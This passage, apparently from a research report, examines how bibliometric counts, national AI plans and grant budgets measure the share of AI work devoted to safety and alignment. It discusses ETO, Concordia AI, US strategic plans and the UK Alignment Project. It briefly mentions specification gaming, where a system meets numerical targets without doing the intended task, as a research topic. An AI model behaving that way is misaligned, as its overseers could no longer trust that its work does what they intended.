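The groups appear to have applied the scheme differently. According to the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic in 2020–2022, but Silva and Oduro found that more than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about interpretability and understanding models. The Tracker's model may have kept more of the robustness research on image classifiers.

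Roytburg and Miller's classification is a more independent comparison because it used keywords, a different language model and a broader definition. Based on the published overlap, only about 680 of the 3,172 papers that Silva and Oduro first classed as safety also appear among the matched papers in Roytburg and Miller's study. Some of the gap will come from the keyword filter and from titles that did not match, and some may come from differences in the years covered. Even so, which papers count as safety research depends heavily on the method.

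The agreement between the two conference series therefore shows that other people can repeat this kind of count and get a similar result, but it is much weaker evidence that the boundary between safety and other research is in the right place. The steep rise after 2023 is better supported than the share in any single year, because it is so large and appears at conferences that only one of the groups covered.

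### Countries

ETO has published three sets of country figures. The share of safety articles with American authors halved between the first and the latest:

| Edition | Years | All safety articles | With US authors | With Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% (about 12,000) | 12% (about 3,600) |
| ETO, second | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% (about 13,500) | 12% (about 5,400) |
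| ETO, latest table | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% (11,829) | 12% (6,772) |

The total of 56,000 comes from dividing the latest country counts by their shares. The American and Chinese counts in the earlier rows are ETO's rounded totals multiplied by its rounded percentages.

The number of American safety articles grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's latest table, so the fall in the American share does not mean that American researchers lost interest in safety. Some of the fall is real, however, because output grew much faster elsewhere, by 365% in China and 1,481% in India.

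The change in the years covered cannot explain all of the difference. The latest table drops 2018 and adds 2024, when American researchers published more than in 2018, so the American count should have risen. Instead, it fell by about 1,700.

By a rough calculation, the revision seems to have removed nearly a fifth of the American articles. If American output grew steadily by 66% between 2019 and 2024, it rose from about 1,500 articles a year to about 2,500. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should then have added about 1,000 articles to the earlier 13,500, for a total of about 14,500, but the table lists 11,829.

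ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes several changes that could have caused this. ETO rebuilt its records of authors' organisations and countries, and warned that some counts had fallen as a result. It removed the articles that came only from Web of Science, a commercial database, which reduced its publications by about 7%. It also replaced the model that assigns articles to research fields.

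The loss of Web of Science would account for about 1,000 of the 2,700 missing American articles. ETO found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so it should have lowered the counts without changing the shares much. The corrected affiliations are more likely to have changed the American share.

Without the revision, the American share would have been about 14,500 out of 56,000, or 26%. By this estimate, the change of years explains four points of the fall from 30% to 21%, and the revision explains five. If the revision also removed 7% of the world total, the change of years explains closer to six points and the revision closer to three. Either way, a substantial part of the fall comes from better or different data, not from what researchers did.

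The earlier fall from 40% to 30% is even less likely to be real. ETO's total rose by 15,000 articles between the first two editions, while the American count rose by only about 1,500. If the editions differed only in the years they covered, American authors would have written about 15% of the world's safety articles in 2023, after averaging 40% over the previous six years. Such a large drop in one year is implausible, so ETO's data probably changed between these editions too.

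One possible reason is that ETO cannot identify a country for every article but seems to keep the unidentified articles in the denominator. The shares of the United States, China and Europe added up to 71% in the first edition and 60% in the second. Either other countries gained 11 points in a year, or more articles had no known country.

Some of the most-cited safety articles probably come from the ten leading countries but lack the records to show it. In the latest table, those countries account for at most 74% of these articles, even if no article had authors from two of them. South Korea is in tenth place with 99. At least 15 more countries would each have to publish almost that many to account for the remaining 1,400 or so.

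The ratio between two countries is more reliable than either country's share if their records are about equally incomplete. There were about 3.3 American safety articles for each Chinese one in the first edition, 2.5 in the second and 1.7 in the latest table. The latest figure is an average over six years. If both countries' output grew steadily, American authors wrote about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and Chinese authors about 2,100. China may therefore have nearly caught up under ETO's broad definition of safety research.

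Safety's share of each country's own AI research requires a different denominator. ETO found that 18% of AI articles in 2017–2022 had American authors, 25% had Chinese authors and 17% had European authors. Combining these with the first edition's safety figures gives:

- United States: about 12,000 of 216,000 articles, or 5.6%
- Europe: about 5,700 of 204,000 articles, or 2.8%
- China: about 3,600 of 300,000 articles, or 1.2%

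The American and Chinese results are close to the 5% and 1% that Semafor published. They depend on the first edition's American share of 40%, which now looks too high. ETO's corrections presumably also lowered the count of American AI articles, so an analyst would have to recalculate both numbers from the current data.

### The problem of counting Chinese research

ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so it understates China's share of the world total. The effect on safety's share of Chinese AI research is less clear, because these articles are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Including them would raise that share only if safety were more common in them than in English-language articles by Chinese authors, and no published count compares the two.

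Adding the Chinese articles would also create a translation problem. As *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains, the usual Chinese term for AI safety also covers AI security, so a search for the term would return articles on both. An analyst who translated every result as "safety" could greatly overstate China's interest in alignment.

The report comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that follows AI safety in the country. Concordia counts more narrowly than ETO, including only papers and preprints on frontier AI safety to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. The papers must be about large models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia found an average of six a month over seven months in 2023, then nearly 15 a month over the following six months.

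Concordia AI published a new edition in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The new edition counts about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that about one in ten papers in Concordia's database comes from Shanghai AI Lab.

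The rise from 36 to 57 is less informative than it looks because it compares only two months. Monthly counts of this size can easily vary by six or seven papers by chance, and researchers often release papers around conference deadlines. The longer rise, from six a month in 2023 to 57 in April 2026, is far too large to be due to chance, but some of it may have occurred because the count includes only papers that study large models, which many more researchers now use.

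Concordia found relatively little interpretability research in China in 2024, whereas interpretability is the largest topic at the international conferences. According to its report, this is partly because Concordia excludes research on smaller models, which includes much interpretability work. *Whose Safety?* includes such research, so comparing it with Concordia's report cannot show whether Chinese researchers neglect the subject.

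Concordia's count of fifteen papers a month, or 180 a year, is less than a tenth of the roughly 2,100 safety articles that ETO's table implies for Chinese authors in 2024. Most of the difference must come from ETO's much broader definition of safety.

Concordia's figures have no denominator. To turn 57 papers into a share, an analyst would need the number of Chinese AI papers in the same month, collected by the same rules. Comparing China with the United States would also require applying Concordia's definition to American papers.

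## What national plans and research roadmaps show

Governments and scientific bodies publish plans for research they want, and analysts count the topics in these plans as they do in published papers. The results depend even more on the method than counts of papers do, because the analyst first has to decide how to divide a single long text into items to count.

### Turning a text into a share

Analysts usually count headings, numbered recommendations, sentences or mentions of a word. They assign each one to a topic on a list, which researchers call coding, and divide the number assigned to a given topic by the total.

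Headings are quick to count and easy for others to check, but a heading gets the same weight whether one paragraph or ten pages follow it. Counting headings also sets a minimum share for any topic that has its own. The 2025 panel report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has 17 topics, with ethics and safety combined into one, so each topic gets about 6%, however little the panel cared about it.

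Counting sentences measures the length of a discussion better, but the analyst has to make hundreds of judgements, and one sentence can list five topics. A program can count mentions in seconds, but it produces the same false hits as any keyword search.

The share of a plan's actions that concern alignment depends on how the actions are counted. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains 103 recommendations, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). An online list by Curl gives about 125 to 150 actions for the same plan, depending on how one counts work shared by several agencies. If five of the actions concerned alignment, their share would be 4.9% by the first count and as little as 3.3% by the second.

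### One plan measured several ways

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is a good test case because it is official and detailed, and it mentions alignment directly. The council coordinates science policy across the US government and wrote the plan to focus federal spending on AI research.

The fourth of the plan's nine strategies is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. By that count, safety's share is 11%. The strategies also contain 47 "lines of effort", each with its own sub-heading. Only two of these, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI", belong to the safety strategy.

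| Unit | Safety and security | All nine strategies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| Pages | 2 | 35 | 6% |
| Lines of effort | 2 | 47 | 4% |
| Lines of effort, without security | 1 | 47 | 2% |

Pages are probably the fairest of these units. Counting lines of effort understates safety because the lines vary so much in size. The AI workforce strategy has ten in four pages, while the safety strategy has two in two pages.

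Alignment takes up much less of the text than safety does. Three of the safety strategy's 40 sentences deal with long-term risks, including existential risk from artificial general intelligence and "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task its designers wanted. A fourth sentence, in the part on security, lists metrics for "goal alignment" among open problems. These four sentences make up 10% of a strategy that fills 6% of the pages, so alignment gets roughly 0.6% of the plan. The share stays below 1% even with the two sentences in the ethics strategy that call for research on "values-aligned" design.

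ETO's broad definition of safety includes explainability, bias and testing, which the plan mostly covers under Strategy 3 (ethical, legal and societal implications) and Strategy 6 (standards and benchmarks). Counting both along with the safety strategy raises safety's share of the plan to three of nine strategies, or 11 of 35 pages. These figures are upper limits because the added strategies also discuss the future of work and data standards for manufacturing.

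A word search doesn't help much. The introduction and the first seven strategies use "align" or a related word six times. Three of these uses refer to values, two to coordination between people or organisations, and only one to the goals of an AI system.

Whether a plan mentions a subject at all can be more informative than how much it says about it. Staff from agencies as different as NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Agriculture helped write the plan, and by 2023 they were willing to name existential risk from AI as a subject that needs more research. A scientist seeking a federal grant for such work could quote them.

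None of the counts shows how the government ranked its strategies, and Strategy 4 is not necessarily its fourth priority. The clearest statement of rank is in the strategy on fundamental research, which calls investment in assurance and trust "of particular importance" and refers readers to Strategies 3 and 4. Most analysts would assign that sentence to another topic, but it is better evidence of a stated priority than the number of pages.

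The government received more than 60 responses when it asked for comments on the plan. By the writers' count, most referred either to ethical, legal and societal issues or to safety and security. The writers took this as a sign of "heightened priority" for safe and fair AI across academia, industry and the public. However, some respondents may have mentioned these subjects only in passing, and the respondents were not a random sample of the public.

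### The American plans from 2016 to 2026

The first American plan came out in 2016. The White House (2016) described it as a framework for identifying scientific needs and tracking the progress of investments. The privacy group EPIC reported in *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019) that the 2019 update kept the original seven strategies, including the one on safety and security. The update also added an eighth on partnerships with universities, industry and other countries. The 2023 update added a ninth on international collaboration.

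Safety's share of the strategies fell from 14% in 2016 to 12.5% in 2019 and 11% in 2023 because the number of strategies grew. No government had dropped the safety strategy.

Comparing successive plans shows what was added or removed. The 2023 update includes text from the two earlier plans, so an analyst could code only the new passages. This would better reflect what officials were thinking about in 2023, although they presumably still agreed with much of what they kept.

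Comparing a plan with the advice its writers received is also useful. CSET's *Recommendations to OSTP on the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* gave the government 15 suggestions for updating the plan. The first was to be cautious about long-term research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI. The 2023 update has a line of effort called "Pursuing Research on Scalable General-Purpose AI Systems", which calls for safeguards and for defences against attack but does not discuss whether to pursue the research. A count would include the safeguards but would not show that the government didn't take CSET's advice.

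In April 2025, the new administration asked the public how to rewrite its predecessor's plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) lists 12 example research areas that could receive priority. One is "AI standards, security and reliability", and another mentions robustness. The words "safety" and "ethics" do not appear in the notice. "Aligned" appears once, in a statement that the new research plan will be aligned with the administration's AI Action Plan.

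The vocabulary clearly changed, but this is weaker evidence that the government no longer wanted the research. In the notice, the government said that other areas could be relevant and asked particularly about those that industry is unlikely to address. Officials could have left out alignment research because they expected AI companies to do enough of it. Three months later, the Action Plan recommended investment in AI interpretability, control and robustness, and called for a new national research plan.

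The administration's National Security Science and Technology Strategy used similar terms in August 2026. *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the document lists AI and autonomy among 15 critical technology areas. That area has 12 subfields, including "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security". These two make up 17% of the subfields, a higher share than the safety strategy had in any of the three research plans.

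This does not show that safety had become more important to the government. The 2026 document is about national security, and its list covers technologies in which the United States intends to lead. "Control" could mean preventing a system from pursuing its own goals, or making military systems obey commands reliably. The strategy also describes its subfields as illustrative rather than comprehensive, and more detailed plans for each technology are due to follow. The Next Web similarly cautions that the absence of open-weight AI (models that anyone can download and run) from the list may not reflect a decision against it.

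The new research plan may not exist yet. It is not among the ten latest items on the science office's page of the White House website, dated from late May to late October 2026, though it may have been released earlier or less prominently. One of those items announces more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme on AI for science, so a government can evidently fund AI research on a large scale without first updating its plan.

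### Roadmaps written by researchers

Researchers also write roadmaps, often to persuade governments to pay for their field. In 2019, the Computing Research Association's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* set out three main research themes: integrated intelligence, meaningful interaction and self-aware learning. The roadmap treats security, vulnerability and ethics as themes that run through all its recommendations, but none of the three main themes has safety in its title. Safety's share of the roadmap is therefore 0% if an analyst counts titles and 100% if they count every recommendation with a safety theme running through it.

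The roadmap also proposes a set of national research centres and names two examples, one of which is a "Center on AI Trust and Responsibility". Counting named centres would therefore give a share of 50%. Each centre would have at least 100 full-time faculty, 200 AI engineers and 500 students. This size is more informative than such percentages because it shows that the roadmap proposes a major institution devoted to trust and responsibility, although the centre's name doesn't indicate how much of its work would concern alignment.

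The Singapore Consensus of 2025 covers only safety research, so every item in it would count towards the numerator, and an analyst can't use it to calculate a share of AI research. An analyst could still use it to find what fraction of the proposed safety research concerns alignment, or as a source of topics for coding other documents, as Silva and Oduro did.

### National strategies in Africa

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, rated whole documents instead of calculating shares. They read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. They considered sorting the statements by topic with a program but decided the collection was too small and too varied in length, language and type.

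Iluobe and Selvan rated 14 African AI strategies on their emphasis on economic development, their attention to safety, and how detailed their plans for implementation were. They also classified each strategy's tone as enthusiastic, cautious or "instrumental", meaning that it treats AI as a development tool that needs managing. All 14 scored high for development. On safety, two scored high, five medium-high, one medium and six low. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to AI safety.

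The ratings only partly support this conclusion, since half of the strategies scored medium-high or high for safety. Iluobe and Selvan also describe the attention to safety as "uneven", which fits their table better.

Their finding about which risks governments discuss matters more for measuring alignment. They distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation and algorithmic bias, from "structural" ones, such as concentration of power and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. They found that governments wrote mostly about proximate risks and hardly at all about structural ones. If that is right, a strategy with a high safety score may contain nothing about alignment.

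Readers can't check this finding from the published ratings, which combine both kinds of risk in one score. Kenya's strategy, one of the examples, also fits the finding poorly because it discusses "platform power" and data colonialism, which sound a lot like the concentrated power and dependence on foreign technology that Iluobe and Selvan consider largely missing. Iluobe and Selvan do not report that a second person rated the documents, so it is unclear whether someone else would have separated the two kinds of risk in the same way.

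The type of document also affects the result. Nine countries and the African Union have separate safety ratings for their strategies and their public statements. The statements scored lower in four cases and higher in only one, South Africa. Ethiopia's strategy was rated medium-high, but its statements were rated low. Neither source is clearly a better guide to what governments will do. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often set goals a government lacks the capacity to carry out, and the content of a speech depends on the occasion and audience.

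Paying little attention to alignment could also be sensible for countries that mostly use advanced AI built elsewhere. Iluobe and Selvan consider a version of this argument, in which safety is a luxury for governments that still need to provide electricity and healthcare. They answer that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already causing harm, and that early decisions about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse. This is a good argument for regulating current systems and joining international negotiations, but a much weaker one for spending a small research budget on alignment.

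### Mapping documents with a language model

Reading every document in full takes a long time, and analysts who use different topic lists can't easily compare their results. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, tried to address both problems. They work at the Japan AI Safety Institute, which has a standard list of 15 kinds of safety activity. Their aim was to compare policy documents with each other, but the same method could produce the numerators for a share. It works in three steps:

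1. A language model extracts the activities in a document. An activity is a piece of work that a particular actor should do, and the model has to support each one with a quotation.
2. The model assigns each activity to exactly one of the 15 categories and records how confident it is. If its confidence is below 0.6, it has to suggest a second category as well.
3. Another model takes two documents, summarises what each contains in a given category, and scores their similarity from 0 to 5.

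ChatGPT-5.2 did the first two steps for ten documents, including the 2025 AI Action Plan, the Singapore Consensus and the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute. Five other models then did the third step separately, comparing the institute's agenda with each of the other nine documents. The choice of model affected the scores considerably, and the researchers recommend combining several models.

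Three AI safety researchers checked the similarity scores for two of the nine pairs. On average, the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points, a large error on a six-level scale. Semitsu and colleagues conclude that the method is suitable for drafting comparisons that people then review, but not for use without human review.

They also report that the three researchers agreed closely, but the standard deviation of the published scores was above one point in 8 of 30 comparisons. For instance, the three gave scores of 4, 5 and 2 when comparing the Action Plan with the British agenda on international cooperation. The researchers worked from activities and summaries that the models had produced, so they were also unlikely to notice anything the models had left out.

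Semitsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the first two steps, which is the most serious gap for measuring shares. A share depends on how many activities the model finds and how it categorizes them, not on the similarity scores. Two documents could score 5 on a topic even if each contained only one matching sentence about it.

The sorting can go wrong. In one published example, the British institute wrote that it had hired technical experts and formed partnerships with other researchers, and the model put this under "Human Capital Investment and Education", a category about improving digital literacy. An analyst who added up that category could mistake the recruitment of safety researchers for public education.

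The category list also has no separate category for alignment. "Alignment" is a keyword under "AI Safety Evaluation and Red-Teaming", next to robustness and test-beds, and another category covers safety science in general. A model could reasonably put alignment research in either, and neither total would measure alignment alone. To measure alignment's share, an analyst would have to add a category for it, then have people check a sample of the original documents.

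### Whether plans affect later research

One objection to all these counts is that a government can mention a topic in a plan while committing almost nothing to it. Defenders can reply that agencies use plans to decide what research to invite, so the wording eventually affects what researchers do.

There is some evidence for this in the United States. The White House's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) set out which areas of AI research mattered most, and the first directive in the executive order behind it was for agencies to prioritize AI research in their annual budgets. The government still links research priorities to the budget. In September 2025, the heads of the White House budget and science offices sent agencies a memo on research priorities for the 2027 budget. AI and quantum computing came first, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

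Agencies can also respond quickly to a national plan. About a week after the AI Action Plan came out, the American Institute of Physics (2025) reported that the National Science Foundation had promised several initiatives in response, including new funding for its AI research institutes. But the institutes already existed, and the foundation might have continued to fund them without the plan.

The Wilson Center has reviewed progress on all 103 recommendations in the Action Plan. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for 7 and partially implemented 54. Work was in progress on another 9. The remaining 33 could not be verified from public information, which doesn't mean that nobody had acted on them.

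Most of the evidence of progress in the audit consisted of documents, such as guidance, requests for information and calls for funding proposals. Progress was clearest where a department could carry out a recommendation by publishing something. The audit found much less evidence of results that depend on construction, new spending or cooperation between several organisations. Because a call for proposals is a published document, a plan could well influence which calls an agency issues.

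These examples mostly concern AI research in general, and they don't show that a few sentences about alignment in a plan lead to more alignment research. A better test would follow a topic that entered a plan on a known date. For instance, an analyst could count federal funding calls that mention interpretability or control before and after the July 2025 Action Plan, then do the same for similar topics that the plan left out. A larger increase for the included topics would suggest that the plan had an effect, but it wouldn't prove it, because growing scientific interest could have led officials to include those topics and agencies to fund them.

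## What public and philanthropic funding shows

A government may include a safety strategy in its research plan without funding the research, so budgets and grant records are better evidence of what it supports. Most of these records divide money by agency or by broad field of computing. They rarely list alignment separately, so an analyst usually has to add up individual grants to calculate how much it receives.

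### The American budget tables

The official US totals come from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks. NITRD divides AI research into two groups. "Core AI" is research whose main emphasis is AI, such as general work on machine learning. "AI crosscut" is AI research within programmes that mainly concern something else, such as robotics, cybersecurity or large datasets. The distinction can be narrow, since NITRD counts brain-like chips optimised for neural networks as core AI but brain-like computing in general as crosscut.

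The latest totals are in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026):

| Fiscal year | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual) | $2,237.0m | $1,674.3m | $3,911.3m |
| 2025 (estimated) | $2,357.4m | $1,833.9m | $4,191.3m |
| 2026 (proposed) | $1,834.0m | $988.8m | $2,822.8m |

The last row shows what the president requested in May 2025, while the row above it reflects money that Congress had approved, so the one-third drop between them is not necessarily a cut of that size. According to the supplement, agencies tend to end up with more than the request in high-priority fields such as this one. Compared with the $3,316.1 million requested for 2025, the latest request is only 15% lower. Even this comparison is rough, because NITRD may have changed which programmes it counts. Its total for 2024 was about $3.0 billion in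 an earlier edition, 23% less than in the latest one.

"Actual" doesn't mean spent, either. It refers to final budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money.

NITRD's website describes the series as "nondefense", but about 23% of the 2026 total is for the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and its research agency DARPA. Leaving them out lowers the denominator from $2.8 billion to about $2.2 billion.

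The crosscut also depends on each agency's estimate of how much of a programme is AI research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which accounts for 58% of the 2026 crosscut, seems to use fixed percentages. In all three years, it counts as AI 40.3% of its spending on large-scale data, 37.7% of its spending on how people interact with computers, and 24.3% of its spending on high-capability computing. A fresh count of projects each year would be unlikely to give the same percentages. The crosscut therefore can't show whether AI's share of NIH research in these fields is growing.

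Neither group has a budget line for safety or alignment. The closest match is "security and resilience of AI systems", one of six focus areas within core AI. It covers making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, but also defending against AI-driven cyberattacks and model tampering. NITRD publishes no amount for any of the six. The other five range from basic research to partnerships with industry, so there is no basis for assuming equal shares of core AI funding, which would be $306 million each.

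NITRD could publish such a figure if Congress required it. A 2020 law requires the government to report spending on the National AI Research Institutes, a network of research centres led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), so they have had their own budget table, with $72.3 million requested for 2025. The accounting was also meant to follow the strategies in the 2019 national research plan, including one on safety. But the tables divide the money by agency and field, so they don't show what any strategy received.

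To estimate alignment's share, an analyst has to take an agency's award records, identify the AI grants, sort them by topic and check a sample by hand. The denominator should then cover the same agency. Suppose the analyst finds $30 million of alignment research at the NSF in 2026:

| Denominator | Amount | Alignment's share |
|---|---|---|
| NSF core AI | $412.0m | 7.3% |
| NSF core AI and crosscut | $516.7m | 5.8% |
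| Federal core AI | $1,834.0m | 1.6% |
| Federal core AI and crosscut | $2,822.8m | 1.1% |

The two federal shares are minimums unless the analyst has also searched the other agencies, which may fund alignment research too.

### Grants that spending records miss

Award records are also incomplete. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) compared them with notices of funding opportunity, in which federal agencies invite applications. They collected 40,514 notices that agencies outside defence and intelligence had posted between 2009 and 2024. Of these, 633 contained at least one of 13 terms such as "machine learning". They read the matches and removed irrelevant ones, such as those where the term appeared only in a standard appendix, which left 407 notices about AI.

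Bateyko and Levy then checked whether an analyst could have found the same programmes more easily. Only 68 of the 407 notices (17%) had an AI term in the short summary on the government's grants website. For fiscal year 2024, they also searched 31,508 spending transactions connected with the programmes. They found AI terms under 36 of 55 programme listings, so a search of spending records alone would have missed about a third of the listings.

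Spending records are often short and vague. For example, public housing officials used federal crime-prevention grants to buy security cameras, and some used facial recognition to track tenants. The grants' spending records mention neither the cameras nor the facial recognition.

The missing third is a rough measure of hidden AI funding. Bateyko and Levy point out that a record may lack AI terms because the grantee never used AI, and that clerical errors make it hard to match notices to payments. The gap could also be larger than a third, since a listing with one payment described as AI may include other payments not described that way.

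The study also covers only a small part of federal AI research. The NSF and NIH are absent, probably because they post notices on their own websites. Together with the Department of War, they account for 74% of the AI research money in NITRD's 2024 figures.

Fewer than half of the 407 notices were mainly about AI research. Only 124 offered money for AI as a research subject, and 60 for building or using AI tools. Another 108 were for education and careers, 109 suggested AI only as a way to achieve some other aim, and 6 encouraged partnerships with businesses. Counting all 407 as AI research would make the denominator two or three times too large.

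Bateyko and Levy did not search for alignment, but they mention a few notices on related subjects, including a State Department grant for reducing the risk that people use AI to design dangerous chemicals. Spending records probably miss alignment research more often than they miss AI, because alignment is often a small part of a larger project. For example, a record for the grid controller grant might well mention AI but not operator overrides.

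Searching funding notices for alignment terms would show what agencies invited, but not what they paid for. A notice may lead to many grants or none, and its award ceiling is poor evidence of spending. The average ceiling for AI-related programmes was between $250,000 and $8 million at most agencies, but $60.3 million at the Department of Commerce because of its large regional technology hubs. The best approach is to use notices to find promising programmes, then look up their individual awards.

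### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK has a fund specifically for alignment, so analysts do not have to search for the grants. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, another £12 million brought the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and accepted 60. The successful projects came from eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from DSIT, the institute's parent department.

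The fund's definition of alignment is fairly narrow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks for research on preventing AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, or on designing systems that don't attempt such actions. Even so, some of the funded projects would be hard to recognise as alignment work from a summary. One tests a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, in the hope that its results will be easier to predict and steer. A language model sorting abstracts might reasonably classify this as general machine learning. The funder counts it as alignment because it knows why it paid for the work, but critics could say that its label is too broad.

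The department promised a second round for summer 2026, and in March it was still expected, according to the fund's website. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The £27 million is therefore the total from a single round, and analysts shouldn't treat it as a yearly budget.

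The February announcements called the £27 million "available", while the fund's website later said the first round had awarded over £27 million. Both can be true, in which case sixty grants would average about £450,000, within the fund's range of £50,000 to £1 million.

Much of the money may not come from British taxpayers. The contributors include the Canadian and Australian governments, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and several charities and investors. The institute gives an amount only for OpenAI, £5.6 million, so the British government's contribution could be anything up to about £21 million.

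The obvious denominator for UK alignment funding is the AI budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, which has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030. The University of Cambridge's *UKRI Unveils Record £38.6 Billion Investment Plan with New ‘Bucket’ Funding Model* gives two wider denominators, UKRI's whole budget of £38.6 billion for the period and £86 billion for all public research and development.

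| Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fund (£27m) | UKRI's AI funding over four years (£1.6bn) | 1.7% |
| Fund without OpenAI's money (£21.4m) | The same | 1.3% |
| Whole fund | One average year of UKRI's AI funding (£400m) | 6.8% |
| Whole fund | UKRI's entire budget over four years (£38.6bn) | 0.07% |
| Whole fund | All public research and development (£86bn) | 0.03% |

These are ratios rather than true shares, because most of the fund's contributors are outside UKRI. Adding the fund to the denominator would correct this but barely change the 1.7%. The dates are a bigger problem, because the institute announced the grants in February 2026, just before the four-year period began. The 1.7% is therefore a reasonable estimate for that period only if the UK funds about one such round every four years.

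Even the figure for UKRI's AI funding is uncertain. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reports that AI spending will rise to almost £400 million a year by 2030. If spending reaches that level only at the end, the four-year total will be less than £1.6 billion, so the two figures probably cover different activities. The UK government says the £1.6 billion includes work UKRI will do for a government department and excludes other AI money in UKRI's budget.

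The numerator leaves out other British alignment research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious projects, contributes to the Alignment Project and also runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that include specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system stays within set limits. UKRI's AI strategy includes explainable AI and systems with a human in the loop, some of which would count as alignment.

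In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Counting this alongside the fund, in both the numerator and the denominator, would raise the share from 1.7% to 8.4%. But that share would cover frontier safety more broadly, because the institute also tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

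The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. This laboratory is a defence against misuse and would not count as alignment research. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. An analyst should list these credits separately from the cash, because companies usually value credits at the price a customer would pay, which can be far more than the cost of providing the service.

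### Rules for counting money

Suppose a ministry budgets €3 million in 2026 for research on controlling AI systems. In 2027, it awards €2 million to a single four-year project, which receives €500,000 a year. An analyst could count the money in four ways:

| Rule | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeted | €3m | – | – | – | – | €3m |
| Committed | – | €2m | – | – | – | €2m |
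| Spent | – | €0.5m | €0.5m | €0.5m | €0.5m | €2m |
| Full value of active grants | – | €2m | €2m | €2m | €2m | €8m |

Any of these can be useful on its own, although nobody should add up the last row over several years. A percentage is misleading if its numerator and denominator follow different rules. If the ministry spent €50 million on AI research in 2027, the project accounted for 1% of that year's spending, but dividing the whole €2 million award by €50 million would give 4%.

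Funders can also commit more than they end up paying. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a separate fund for safety and security research that normally pays monthly in arrears, and only after researchers report on agreed milestones. If a project stops early, part of its award may never be spent.

Shared funding is easy to count more than once. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, a British fund, is a $7.5 million grant that the charity Renaissance Philanthropy administers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The same money could appear in OpenAI's donations, the charity's grants and the British fund, so an analyst who added all three would count $22.5 million. International totals have the same problem if Canada reports its contribution as Canadian safety spending while the UK reports the whole fund.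 Analysts can avoid this by counting money only where it starts or only where researchers receive it.

Currency conversion can cause smaller errors. Business Today converts the £27 million to $34 million, but the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution gives about $36 million.

Deciding how much of a mixed project to count is harder. Donor countries face a similar problem with climate aid, because they have to report how much of their aid concerns climate change. They use the OECD's "Rio markers", which classify climate change as a principal objective of a project, a significant objective, or not an objective. The markers record a project's purpose but not how much of the money serves it. A €10 million road with €1 million of extra flood protection might have climate change as a significant objective. Counting the whole project would then overstate climate spending tenfold, and counting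 a standard 40% of it would overstate it fourfold.

Donors decide which of their own aid projects to mark as climate-related, and they benefit from reporting more climate aid. An "alignment marker" for research grants would create the same temptation to overcount if governments competed to look responsible. It would be safer to ask each grantee what fraction of the budget pays for alignment work, and to have outsiders check a sample.

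### Totals for philanthropy

There are no official statistics on charitable funding, so the best-known totals come from people with strong views about it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of groups that warn about AI catastrophe, has tried to trace their money. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a few philanthropists, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest, had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured, and Open Philanthropy objected.

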